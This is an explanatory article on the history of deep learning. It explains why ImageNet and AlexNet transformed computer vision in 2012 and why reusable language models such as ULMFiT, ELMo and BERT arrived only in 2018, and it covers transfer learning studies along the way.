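# Why deep learning transformed computer vision in 2012 and language processing only around 2018

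## What happened in 2012 and in 2018

Deep learning is a form of machine learning in which a program called a neural network learns a task from examples, passing its input through many layers of calculation. Computer vision, the study of how computers can interpret images, reorganised around deep learning in the years after 2012. Natural language processing (NLP), which deals with text, made a comparable shift only around 2018.

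The 2012 event was a contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. ImageNet's makers had run it every year since 2010, using part of their database of about 14 million photographs labelled with nouns from the WordNet dictionary. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network now known as AlexNet. It failed to name the right category in five guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up (ImageNet, 2012). According to the timetable in ImageNet (2012), the organisers released the training photographs in June, closed entries on 30 September and published the full results on 13 October.

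The change in language processing came from four groups between January and October 2018. They presented language models, which are networks trained to predict words from the words around or before them, and showed that one such model could serve many tasks. Howard and Ruder (2018) introduced ULMFiT in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations* and set new records on six tasks. OpenAI followed with GPT. *BERT*, by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), then reported the best results to date on eleven tasks with a model from Google.

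Much happened between 2012 and 2018, a good deal of it in language processing. The dates below for 2013 to 2017 come from Ruder's *A Review of the Neural History of Natural Language Processing*.

| Date | Field | Development | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Vision | ImageNet | A database of labelled photographs; the yearly contest began in 2010 |
| October 2012 | Vision | AlexNet | A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image; winner of the contest |
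| 2013 | Language | word2vec | A fast way to learn word vectors: lists of numbers standing for words, with similar lists for words used alike |
| 2014–2016 | Language | Neural translation | Networks that read a sentence in one language and write it in another; Google began adopting them in 2016 |
| 2017 | Language | Transformer | An architecture that relates all positions in a text to one another at once |
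| January 2018 | Language | ULMFiT | A reusable language model built on a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward |
| February 2018 | Language | ELMo | Word vectors that change with the sentence around the word |
| Mid-2018 | Language | GPT | A reusable Transformer that predicts each word from the words before it |
| October 2018 | Language | BERT | A reusable Transformer that fills in hidden words from both sides |

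### What a network learns

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. AlexNet had 60 million of them. Numbers go in at one end (the colour values of each pixel, say), every layer combines them using its weights, and an answer comes out at the other end. Before training the weights are random and the answers are worthless. Training repeats one small correction a great many times: show the network an example, measure how wrong its answer is, work out for every weight whether raising or lowering it would shrink the error, and move it slightly in that direction. Howard and Ruder give the standard rule:

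θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η · ∇J(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the error, ∇J for the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η for the step size.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by it. The input is 2, the correct output is 6, and w starts at 2. The network outputs 4, so the squared error is 4. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8, which is negative, so raising w should reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.4 to 2.4. The output becomes 4.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. Another step would reduce it further.

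In a network with many layers, the hard part is computing all those slopes. Backpropagation does this by working backwards from the error at the output. The method was not new in 2012. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Yann LeCun used it to train networks that read handwriting, and banks were processing cheques with them by the mid-1990s.

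During training, the network learns useful patterns because they reduce the error, without anyone specifying what an edge or a dog looks like. In networks trained on ImageNet, the early layers come to respond to edges and the later ones to parts and whole objects. Edges are useful for many visual tasks besides naming the object in a photograph, so a trained network can be useful for tasks other than the one it was trained on.

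### Where the right answers come from

The correction step needs a right answer to compare against. In supervised learning, people supply it by labelling each example, which takes time. Someone looks at a photograph and labels it "strawberry", or reads a film review and labels it negative. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017) has one such negative review in its test data: "Too slow for a younger crowd, too shallow for an older one".

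In self-supervised learning the data contain the answer already. Cut a sentence off after "The service was poor, but the food was" and have the network predict the next word. The example comes from Ruder, in *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, a 2018 essay that gave the comparison between the two fields its usual name. A sensible guess such as "delicious" takes some grammar, some idea of how people describe food, and a grasp of the contrast that "but" introduces. Any ordinary text will do as training material, and no one has to label it. (Papers from the period mostly call this "unsupervised" learning.)

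Pretraining is training a network on a broad first task, with or without human labels, so that its weights can be reused for other tasks. Fine-tuning continues training those weights on the target task, usually with far fewer examples. Howard and Ruder, for instance, pretrained a language model on 28,595 Wikipedia articles and then fine-tuned it to separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. With 100 labelled reviews, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. Another method takes less computation because it freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small new component on the network's outputs.

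Transfer is the gain on one task from having trained on another. McCann, Bradbury and colleagues measured it in *Learned in Translation* (2017) by changing only the input to a question-answering network. The network scored 65.4 when each word started as a random list of numbers and 76.0 when each started as a pretrained word vector. Adding the output of a second network already trained to translate English into German raised the score to 79.5. Training on translation therefore improved question answering by 3.5 points beyond the gain from word vectors.

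A benchmark is a shared dataset and score on which researchers compare systems. For the 2012 contest, the organisers gave every team the same 1.2 million labelled training photographs and withheld the labels of the test photographs. A program was credited with recognising a beagle if "beagle" was among its top five guesses. The top-5 error, which is the 15.3% given above, is the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong. GLUE, a language benchmark from 2018, averages a system's scores over several tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

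### Two meanings of "ImageNet moment"

The phrase "ImageNet moment" can mean a decisive contest win, where a new method beats the old ones by so much on a trusted test that researchers change their methods. It can also mean the arrival of a pretrained model that others can download and adapt, after which few people start from random weights. The length of the gap between vision and language depends on which meaning is used.

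Vision had both within about two years. AlexNet won in October 2012. A year later, *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013) trained a close copy of it on ImageNet, froze the weights, and added a simple classifier to recognise objects in a different collection of photographs. With 30 labelled images per category, this reached 86.9% accuracy, 2.6 points above the best earlier system, and the group promised to release the weights publicly. By March 2014, *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (Sharif Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues, 2014) had used another ImageNet-trained network to beat heavily tuned systems at tasks as different as recognising indoor scenes and telling flower species apart.

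In language, a clear win over older methods came before a model that researchers could reuse across tasks. The nearest thing to a contest win was in machine translation. In Ruder's account, the general design for neural translation dates from 2014. Attention, which lets the network look back at the source sentence while it writes, then helped neural systems outperform the older phrase-based ones. When Google began to switch in 2016, it replaced 500,000 lines of code with a 500-line network, according to Google's Jeff Dean. The win was decisive, but it was in one task, and it did not give researchers working on other language tasks a common model to build on. McCann and colleagues were trying to turn translation networks into such a model in 2017, and they described transfer beyond word vectors as still "far less pervasive" in language than in vision.

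From 2013, language researchers routinely reused pretrained word vectors, but only as the first layer of their networks. The layers above still started from random weights for each new task. Ruder compares this to giving a vision system knowledge of edges and nothing else.

Deep learning's contest win in language came three or four years after its win in vision, if translation is accepted as the equivalent. Reusable language models arrived during 2018, between four and five years after reusable vision models appeared in October 2013. The familiar six-year figure overstates the delay because it measures from vision's contest win to language's reusable models.

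By early 2018, as Howard and Ruder pointed out, deep learning already held the best results on many language tasks, but researchers trained those networks from scratch, on large datasets and over days. Neural networks had largely been shown to work on text, so the question is why researchers did not yet have a whole trained network worth reusing for other tasks.

### Where the comparison comes from

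The phrase, as applied to language, comes from Ruder's essay. The essay appeared in The Gradient's *Perspectives* (2018) series, whose listing dates it to 8 July 2018, three months before BERT. The models it praises are therefore ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT. Ruder was not a neutral observer, since he had co-written the ULMFiT paper. The phrase still caught on quickly, and by 29 August Fast Forward Labs' *breakthroughs in transfer learning for natural language processing* (2018) was quoting it to business readers.

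Ruder uses both meanings in the essay. He writes that AlexNet's win arguably set off the boom in deep learning, and he describes the reuse of ImageNet weights as a breakthrough of similar importance. His claim about language, though, is based on reuse. He thought it very likely that within a year practitioners would be downloading pretrained language models instead of word vectors, much as people in vision already started from ImageNet models. BERT was released with its code and weights free to download, which fitted that forecast well.

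Researchers were looking for an ImageNet for language before the slogan appeared. In May 2017 Conneau and colleagues proposed using a dataset of sentence pairs, labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, for the kind of pretraining that ImageNet had made possible in vision. In August McCann and colleagues suggested that translation data might have similar potential. Researchers in other fields were making the same comparison. *Where have we been?*, a retrospective by two of ImageNet's creators (Fei-Fei and Deng, 2017), lists SpaceNet, ShapeNet, MusicNet and a "Medical ImageNet" among the datasets that followed ImageNet. Both language proposals of 2017 relied on examples with human-made answers, whereas Ruder argued a year later for pretraining on plain text by predicting the next word.

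There are five main explanations for why language came later:

1. Images and text differ as raw material: pixels mean little one by one, so a deep network has a great deal to discover in them, while words arrive already carrying meaning.

2. Language had no labelled dataset that taught general skills in the way that sorting ImageNet's photographs did.

3. Vision had a clearer benchmark, with one large contest and one headline score, while language researchers spread their efforts over many separate tasks.

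4. Language needed more computing power, and an architecture that could process the words of a text in parallel.

5. Research habits and software slowed adoption, including a shortage of know-how about fine-tuning language models, which is the cause that Howard and Ruder themselves put forward.

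## How ImageNet was built and how AlexNet won its contest

Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet in 2007, as a new assistant professor at Princeton. Most vision researchers worked on algorithms and gave little thought to the training images. Li suspected that the images were limiting the algorithms' performance. As a doctoral student she had assembled Caltech 101, a dataset of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had noticed that programs did better with larger and more varied training sets. According to Understanding AI, which draws on Li's memoir, the new project's ambition came from the vision scientist Irving Biederman's estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object. Li and Krishna write in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (2022) that the most popular dataset of the day covered 20. A few months into the project, a mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way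 too far".

### Building the database

Li's team took its categories from WordNet, which Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist in the office next door, had spent twenty years helping to build, according to Schwarz's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (2025). WordNet groups words with the same meaning into a "synset", short for synonym set, and arranges the synsets in a tree, where a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. The team kept the roughly 22,000 nouns that a photograph can show and dropped abstractions such as "truth". Using synsets also kept different meanings of the same word apart, since the bank of a river and the bank that lends money have separate entries.

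Deng, Dong and colleagues next looked for pictures by sending each category's synonyms to several image search engines, as they describe in *ImageNet*, the 2009 paper that introduced the database. The engines returned at most about a thousand images per query, and only around 10% of results showed the right thing. The group needed roughly 10,000 candidates to get 500 to 1,000 good photographs per category, so it ran more queries. For example, WordNet defines a whippet as a small dog of greyhound type, so the group searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". It then repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

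People had to check every candidate image. Li planned to hire Princeton students, until she and her student Jia Deng calculated that the job would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut that to about two years. Li and Krishna put the workforce at roughly 50,000 people in 167 countries. Each worker saw a batch of images beside the category's definition and marked the ones that contained the object.

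Workers made mistakes and disagreed, so several of them judged each picture, with more votes for harder categories. Deng and colleagues first had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures from each category, then used the results to estimate how likely a picture was to belong in the category, given its votes. Two yes votes and no noes meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. A third yes raised the chance for "Burmese cat" to 90%. The system then collected votes on each remaining picture until confidence passed a set level. An independent group later checked a sample and found 99.7% of the labels correct.

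The 2009 version of ImageNet held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. By August 2014 it had grown to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The builders had hoped to reach 50 million images by 2011.

Tiny Images, from 2008, was larger than ImageNet, with 80 million pictures, but they measured only 32 pixels a side and nobody had checked them. Deng and colleagues estimated that between 10% and 25% showed what they were supposed to. In a small test, the group ran the same simple matching program on ImageNet's candidate pictures before and after the workers had cleaned them. The program recognised animals better with the clean set, so careful checking had some value apart from size.

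### The contest and its results

ImageNet drew little attention at first. The 2009 conference gave the paper a poster slot instead of a talk, and Li's team started a yearly contest, ILSVRC, partly to attract users. They modeled it on PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition contest that had run since 2005. In 2010 PASCAL VOC had 19,737 images in 20 classes, while ILSVRC opened with 1,461,406 images in 1,000 classes. ILSVRC's classes were also much finer. From 2012 they included 120 dog breeds, while PASCAL VOC had a single class for dogs.

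With this many pictures, the organisers could practically label only one object in each, so they allowed each program five guesses. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and nothing in the picture indicates which of the two the label names.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Runner-up's error | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | 33.6% | Hand-designed features |
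| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 31.0% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 26.2% | Convolutional networks |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 13.0% | Convolutional networks |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 7.3% | Convolutional network |

These figures are for programs trained only on the photographs the organisers supplied. The 15.3% usually quoted for AlexNet comes from an entry that also trained on the rest of ImageNet, so 16.4% is the fairer figure to compare with the runner-up's 26.2%.

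The winners of 2010 and 2011 worked similarly. Researchers had devised formulas, known as features, that summarise a small patch of an image, for example by the directions of the edges in it. A program computed these summaries across each photograph and combined them into one long list of numbers, which a fairly simple classifier took as input. Only the classifier learned from the labels. After the second contest, which drew four teams, Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too difficult for most algorithms.

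The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, so comparisons between those years are slightly inexact. A cleaner comparison comes from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, in which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also tested their design on the 2010 photographs, whose correct labels the organisers had released. Its error rate was 17.0%, against 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best method published since. The lead of almost nine points therefore did not depend on an easier set of categories.

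Russakovsky and colleagues also estimated human error at 5.1%, a figure that became the usual yardstick for "human level" but comes from one volunteer. The volunteer practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, at about one a minute, choosing five categories for each from an on-screen list with 13 example pictures per category. GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same images wrong. A second volunteer, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, got 12.0% wrong, and in nearly half of those errors had overlooked the right category in the list. Most of the first volunteer's errors also had little to do with eyesight. They were mistakes such as confusing similar breeds of dog or not realising that a category existed, so the 5.1% is best read as the score of a diligent person who has studied the list.

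### How AlexNet worked

AlexNet learned its features rather than using hand-designed ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues shrank each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, subtracted the average image, and gave the network the resulting colour values. The network had eight layers with learned weights, and the first five were convolutional.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products. For example, if a row of five pixels has brightness 10, 10, 10, 90 and 90, a filter with the two weights −1 and +1 gives 0, 0, 80 and 0. The output is nonzero only where dark meets light, so the filter detects an edge.

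AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters. Each had 363 weights, covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, and moved across the image four pixels at a time. After training, many responded to edges at a particular angle and others to patches of colour. Later layers applied their own filters to the responses of the layer before, which let them build up from edges to whole objects.

Reusing one filter across the whole image greatly reduces the number of weights. A unit connected to every colour value in AlexNet's 224-by-224-pixel input would need 150,528 weights instead of 363. In the slides for their contest talk, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) counted 630 million connections in the network but only 60 million weights. The design also builds in the sensible assumption that an edge is the same feature wherever it appears in a picture.

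Pooling followed some of the convolutional layers. It kept only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so moving an object by a pixel or two changed the output little. The last three layers connected every unit to every unit in the layer before, and the final one gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. These three layers held nearly all the weights. The five convolutional layers had about 2.3 million, less than 4% of the total, going by the filter sizes in the paper.

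Between layers, a network passes each number through a simple curve, without which many layers could do no more than one. The usual choice was tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out for large inputs. Training depends on slopes, and on the flat parts the slope almost vanishes: at an input of 3 it is about 0.01, so the corrections to the weights become tiny. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

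f(x) = max(0, x)

For any positive input the slope is 1, however large the input, so learning does not stall.

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were sold for video games. Graphics cards suit this work because convolution consists of many small calculations, which the cards can do at once. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half the filters on each and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the photographs.

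The remaining problem was overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues explained the risk with a rough calculation. Picking one category out of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no answers, so each label supplies about ten bits of information. The 1.2 million labels therefore supply about 12 million bits, which is too few to determine the network's 60 million weights.

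They had two main remedies. The first was data augmentation, which makes new training examples out of old ones. The program cut random 224-by-224-pixel squares from each 256-by-256-pixel photograph and flipped half of them left to right. This multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies were very similar. The program also shifted the colours slightly, because an object remains the same when the lighting changes. The second remedy was dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in two of the last three layers at each training step. Each unit therefore had to learn features that were useful in combination with many different sets of other units.

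### What each part contributed

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effect of several parts of the network by comparing versions with and without them. The table lists how many percentage points each part cut from the error rate. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong.

| Part | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the guesses of five networks | 2.6 | 1.8 |
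| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | not given |
| Twice as many filters, using the second card | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging over ten crops of each test photograph | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Normalisation (damping a filter's response where its neighbours respond strongly) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Colour shifts in training | over 1 | not given |
| Overlapping neighbourhoods in pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |

None of these comes close to explaining AlexNet's ten-point lead. Without averaging several networks, AlexNet had an error rate of 18.2% in 2012 and would still have won by eight points.

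The paper gives no error figures for ReLU, random crops or dropout, which were probably the parts that mattered most. On a smaller set of images, a network with ReLU reached a given level of training error six times faster than one with tanh, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. They also reported that without random crops, overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network. The network also overfitted substantially without dropout, though dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. All three made it practical to train a large network on the available photographs and hardware, so their value is hard to separate from the value of the network's size.

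The evidence that AlexNet's depth mattered is clearer. Removing a middle layer raised top-1 error by about two percentage points, even though each of those layers held under 2% of the weights.

### Did the size of the dataset launch deep learning?

Several of the people involved say ImageNet was decisive. The Toronto group calls the dataset the "essential missing ingredient" in an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Olga Russakovsky, who helped to run the contest, told Schwarz much the same. The Toronto group's view carries some weight because the group had less reason than ImageNet's makers to overstate the dataset's importance.

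Still, the data alone cannot explain AlexNet's win. The contest photographs had been available since 2010, and for two years they brought other methods only small gains. Five other teams trained on the same photographs in 2012 and had error rates between 26.2% and 34.5%. A million labelled pictures helped a method that learned its own features far more than one whose features people had fixed in advance.

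Deep learning started winning image-recognition contests without ImageNet. Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and Jürgen Schmidhuber, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, had been training convolutional networks on graphics cards since early 2011. According to Schmidhuber's *2011* (2021), their entry won a contest in recognising German traffic signs that August, with 0.56% errors against an average of 1.16% for the people tested. The organisers' report, *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012), confirms that convolutional networks beat the human volunteers. The whole dataset had 51,840 images in 43 classes.

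Seven months before AlexNet's win, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported records on several other benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs of objects such as birds and planes, the best published error fell from 18.5% to 11.2%. It fell from 10.0% to 6.5% on a set of handwritten Chinese characters with 938,679 training images in 3,755 classes. That training set was almost as large as the ImageNet contest's and had more categories. The earlier CIFAR-10 result disproves Li and Krishna's claim that a team applied a convolutional network to object recognition "for the first time" in the 2012 contest.

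Schmidhuber counts four contest wins before AlexNet's and argues that the only thing that really mattered was speeding up known methods with graphics cards, with ReLU and dropout as helpful extras. The wins are well documented, but his view of what mattered needs some caution because he led the laboratory in question and has long argued that it deserves more credit.

The tasks were narrower, though. Traffic signs are flat, standardised and designed to be easy to tell apart. In his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber grants that the domain is "highly restricted" and that children were still much better at recognising things in general. The ImageNet contest required programs to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in ordinary photographs, from any angle and against any background. Krizhevsky and colleagues, who cite the Swiss work, argued that small datasets are good enough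 for simple recognition tasks but that recognising such varied objects requires much larger ones.

None of the 2012 results tests that argument directly, because the Toronto group did not report how AlexNet did with fewer photographs. It did report that a network first trained on all 15 million images then in ImageNet, and afterwards fine-tuned on the contest set, had an error rate of 16.6% instead of 18.2%. About twelve times as much data thus came with a drop of 1.6 points, some of which may be due to an extra layer in the larger network. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the memory of their graphics cards and the time they were willing to wait.

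Deep learning had already won on smaller problems, and ImageNet arguably let it win on the one that most vision researchers cared about. The winning network, AlexNet, had a thousand times as many weights as the one Yann LeCun described in 1998 for reading documents, but only one more layer. Training it required a very large labelled dataset and cheap parallel hardware, and nobody had both before about 2010.

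### How sharp the break was

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, part of a wider study of sudden jumps in technology, compares the 2012 result with earlier progress. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. At that rate it would have reached 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's 16.4% was 7 points lower, equal to about three more years of progress at the old pace. Measuring in points understates later gains, because cutting the error from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. The jump equals four years of progress when measured on a logarithmic scale and six when measured by the reciprocal of the error. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years, so AlexNet's did not qualify.

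The estimate is fragile because it draws the earlier trend from only two contests, and it leaves out the contests after 2012. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011, 9.4 in 2012, 4.7 in 2013 and 5.0 in 2014. After AlexNet's large one-off gain, the error fell each year by about twice as many points as in 2011, even though much less error remained.

The entrants changed just as quickly. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, counting some groups more than once. The vast majority in 2013 used deep convolutional networks. Within a year of AlexNet's win, nine teams had beaten its 16.4% error rate, including Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone and reached 13.6%. The Toronto group had published its graphics-card code, so newcomers did not have to write the hardest part.

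Thirty-six teams took part in 2014, and almost all used convolutional networks. The University of Oxford's group had come third in 2012 with hand-designed features and an error of 27.0%. Two years later it entered networks with up to 19 layers, more than twice AlexNet's depth, and finished second with an error of 7.3%.

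## How networks trained on ImageNet were reused for other vision tasks

AlexNet's 15.3% error rate measured only its ability to name an object in a photograph. At the 2012 contest's workshop, researchers argued over how far AlexNet's success would carry over to object detection, in which a program must also draw a box around each object it names. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) describe that argument in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* and set out to settle it. Their main obstacle was that the detection datasets of the time were too small to train a network of AlexNet's size, so they started with a network already trained on ImageNet.

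### How reuse works

AlexNet's last layer takes as input 4,096 numbers that describe the photograph, and much of that description is useful for other tasks. To reuse the network, a researcher replaces the last layer with one that has random weights and one output for each category of the new task.

The researcher can then freeze the copied layers and train only the new one, or fine-tune the whole network. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) recommends freezing the copied layers if the new dataset is small, because fine-tuning them would risk overfitting, and fine-tuning them if it is large. Fine-tuning usually takes smaller steps than the original training. Girshick and colleagues used a tenth of the original step size so that training on the new task would not erase what the network had already learned.

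*DeCAF*, the 2013 study mentioned earlier, is an example of the frozen version. Its small dataset was Caltech 101, which has 102 categories, including one for "background" pictures. With 30 training photographs in each category, it had 3,060 in all, few enough for a network of AlexNet's size to memorise. Instead of training the whole network on these photographs, Donahue and colleagues ran each one through their frozen copy of AlexNet and recorded the 4,096 numbers its sixth layer produced. They then trained a linear classifier, with about 418,000 weights to learn, which multiplies those numbers by a set of weights for each category, adds up the products and picks the category with the highest total.

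The classifier reached the 86.9% accuracy given earlier, compared with 65.5% for a small convolutional network that another group had trained without ImageNet. Donahue and colleagues took this as evidence for the value of depth, but the smaller network also lacked the ImageNet training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from that of training. They ran a better test by giving their own network random weights. It then did only about as well as traditional hand-designed features, so the training clearly mattered.

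With a single training photograph per category, accuracy was 33.0%, which is impressive because guessing would be right about 1% of the time. Ruder later cited this study for "good performance" from one example per category, which is generous given that the classifier was wrong about two times out of three.

### Results on other tasks

Donahue and colleagues also trained a classifier on product photographs from Amazon and tested it on webcam pictures of the same kinds of office objects. It classified 53.9% of the pictures correctly using the network's features and 11.1% using a standard hand-designed feature. On a benchmark of 397 kinds of scenes, the gain in accuracy was much smaller, from 38% to about 41%.

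*CNN Features off-the-shelf* covered more tasks. Sharif Razavian and colleagues used OverFeat, a publicly available network similar to AlexNet, and kept its weights fixed for every task. The table compares their results with those of the best systems they list that did not use convolutional networks. Scores are percentages on each benchmark's own measure.

| Task | Best older system | Frozen network |
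|---|---|---|
| Naming objects (PASCAL VOC 2007) | 71.1 | 77.2 |
| Recognising indoor scenes | 64.0 | 69.0 |
| Telling bird species apart | 56.8 | 61.8 |
| Telling flower species apart | 80.7 | 86.8 |
| Finding other photographs of an Oxford building | 81.7 | 68.0 |
| Finding other photographs of a sculpture | 45.4 | 42.3 |

The first four results depended partly on adding cropped and rotated copies of the training pictures. Without them, the network scored 58.4 on indoor scenes and 74.7 on flowers, below the older systems. Still, those systems had taken years of specialised work, while the new method needed little more than a downloaded network and a linear classifier.

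The largest gain came in object detection, where progress had nearly stalled between 2010 and 2012. Girshick and colleagues' system, R-CNN, first used an existing program to propose about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object. It then stretched or squeezed each region to a fixed size and ran it through a network pretrained on ImageNet. Finally, a linear classifier for each category scored the result.

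Detection benchmarks score programs by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a program misses objects or reports ones that are not there. On PASCAL VOC 2010, R-CNN scored 50.2, and 53.7 with an extra step that adjusted the boxes. An older system that used the same method of proposing regions scored 35.1.

On the 2007 version, R-CNN scored 46.2 with a frozen network and 54.2 with a fine-tuned one, while the best older method in the comparison scored 34.3. Progress in the ImageNet contest could now improve detection almost directly. Girshick and colleagues later replaced the network with a 16-layer one from the University of Oxford, using downloaded weights. This raised the score from 58.5 to 66.0, with box adjustment in both cases.

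### Which layers transfer

Yosinski and colleagues measured how reusable each layer is by copying layers from one network to another. They randomly split the 1,000 contest categories into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of the network trained on A, froze them, added new random layers on top, and trained the new layers on B. They repeated this with one to seven copied layers. If the copied layers are general, the resulting network should do as well on B as one trained entirely on B.

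The hybrid did almost exactly as well with one or two copied layers. Its accuracy dropped slightly with three and further with four or more.

Part of that fall came from splitting the network rather than from changing the task. As a control, the group copied layers from network B, froze them and retrained the rest on B. Accuracy still dropped when the split came in the middle of the network, especially after the fourth or fifth layer. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training, and the new upper layers could not recover the match. This explains most of the loss at layers three to five. At layers six and seven, the loss came mainly from features that had become specific to the categories in A.

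Copied layers also worked better when the two tasks were similar. Random halves of ImageNet have a lot in common because similar categories, such as its 13 kinds of cat, are split about evenly between them. Copying seven layers between such halves lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, compared with 25 when the group put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other. Even in the second case, the copied layers did far better than random ones, which brought accuracy down to near chance once there were three of them.

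Fine-tuning the copied layers turned the hybrids' deficit into an average gain of 1.6 points over a network trained only on B, even though B had hundreds of thousands of labelled photographs of its own. The control networks trained for just as long without the same improvement, so the benefit came from the earlier training on A.

### What in ImageNet mattered

Vision researchers disagreed about why ImageNet was successful. Some credited the number of images, some the number of categories, and some the fine distinctions between similar categories, such as breeds of dog. Huh, Agrawal and Efros tested these ideas in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016) by pretraining AlexNet on altered versions of the contest data and fine-tuning it for detection on PASCAL VOC 2007. The last column below shows the share of the full dataset's 17-point gain that each version kept.

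| Pretraining data | Detection score | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 categories, 1.2 million images | 58.3 | 100% |
| 771 categories, leaving out those in PASCAL VOC | 57.8 | 97% |
| Half the images in each category | 57.0 | 92% |
| All the images, relabelled with 127 broad categories | 55.5 | 84% |
| A quarter of the images in each category | 54.6 | 78% |
| 125 categories with 1,000 images each | 50.6 | 55% |
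| None (a figure from another group) | 41.3 | 0% |

Pretraining on ImageNet still helped when the labels lacked fine distinctions, when fewer than the full million images were used, or when the target categories were left out of the training data. Cutting the data to about a tenth reduced the gain, but more than half of it remained.

Huh and colleagues tested only AlexNet, and they noted that a deeper network might make better use of the extra data. They also suspected that tasks like PASCAL VOC were too similar to ImageNet to be a hard test of how general the features were.

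All of these versions used labels that people had carefully checked. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues instead trained networks on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram photographs, with users' unchecked hashtags as labels. After fine-tuning, their best network's top prediction was correct for 85.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 79.8% for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. On COCO, a detection dataset larger than PASCAL VOC, the score rose from 43.7 to 45.2.

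Careful labelling was therefore not essential, but doing without it took far more images and computation. The Instagram set had nearly 3,000 times as many images as the ImageNet contest, and one of the networks took about 22 days to train on 336 graphics cards. Huh and colleagues reported that an earlier attempt with 100 million tagged Flickr photographs had brought no substantial gain over ImageNet.

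Hashtags are also labels, though people didn't write them to train networks. Mahajan and colleagues chose theirs from WordNet nouns. With about a billion images, 1,500 hashtags matched to the ImageNet contest's categories worked best for the contest, while a broader set of 17,000 worked better for a version of ImageNet with 9,000 categories.

### When pretraining stopped helping

By 2018 most vision researchers assumed that a detector should start from ImageNet weights. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained the same detectors from random weights and mostly got equally good results, provided they trained for longer. After 180,000 steps, a typical length, the randomly initialized detector scored 36.8 on COCO, compared with 40.3 for the pretrained one. By 540,000 steps it had caught up. It needed the extra time to learn basic features such as edges and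 textures, which a pretrained network already has. The two methods took roughly the same amount of computation when the ImageNet training was included.

The table gives the best scores with different amounts of training data. PASCAL VOC's measure is more lenient than COCO's, so its scores are not comparable with the others.

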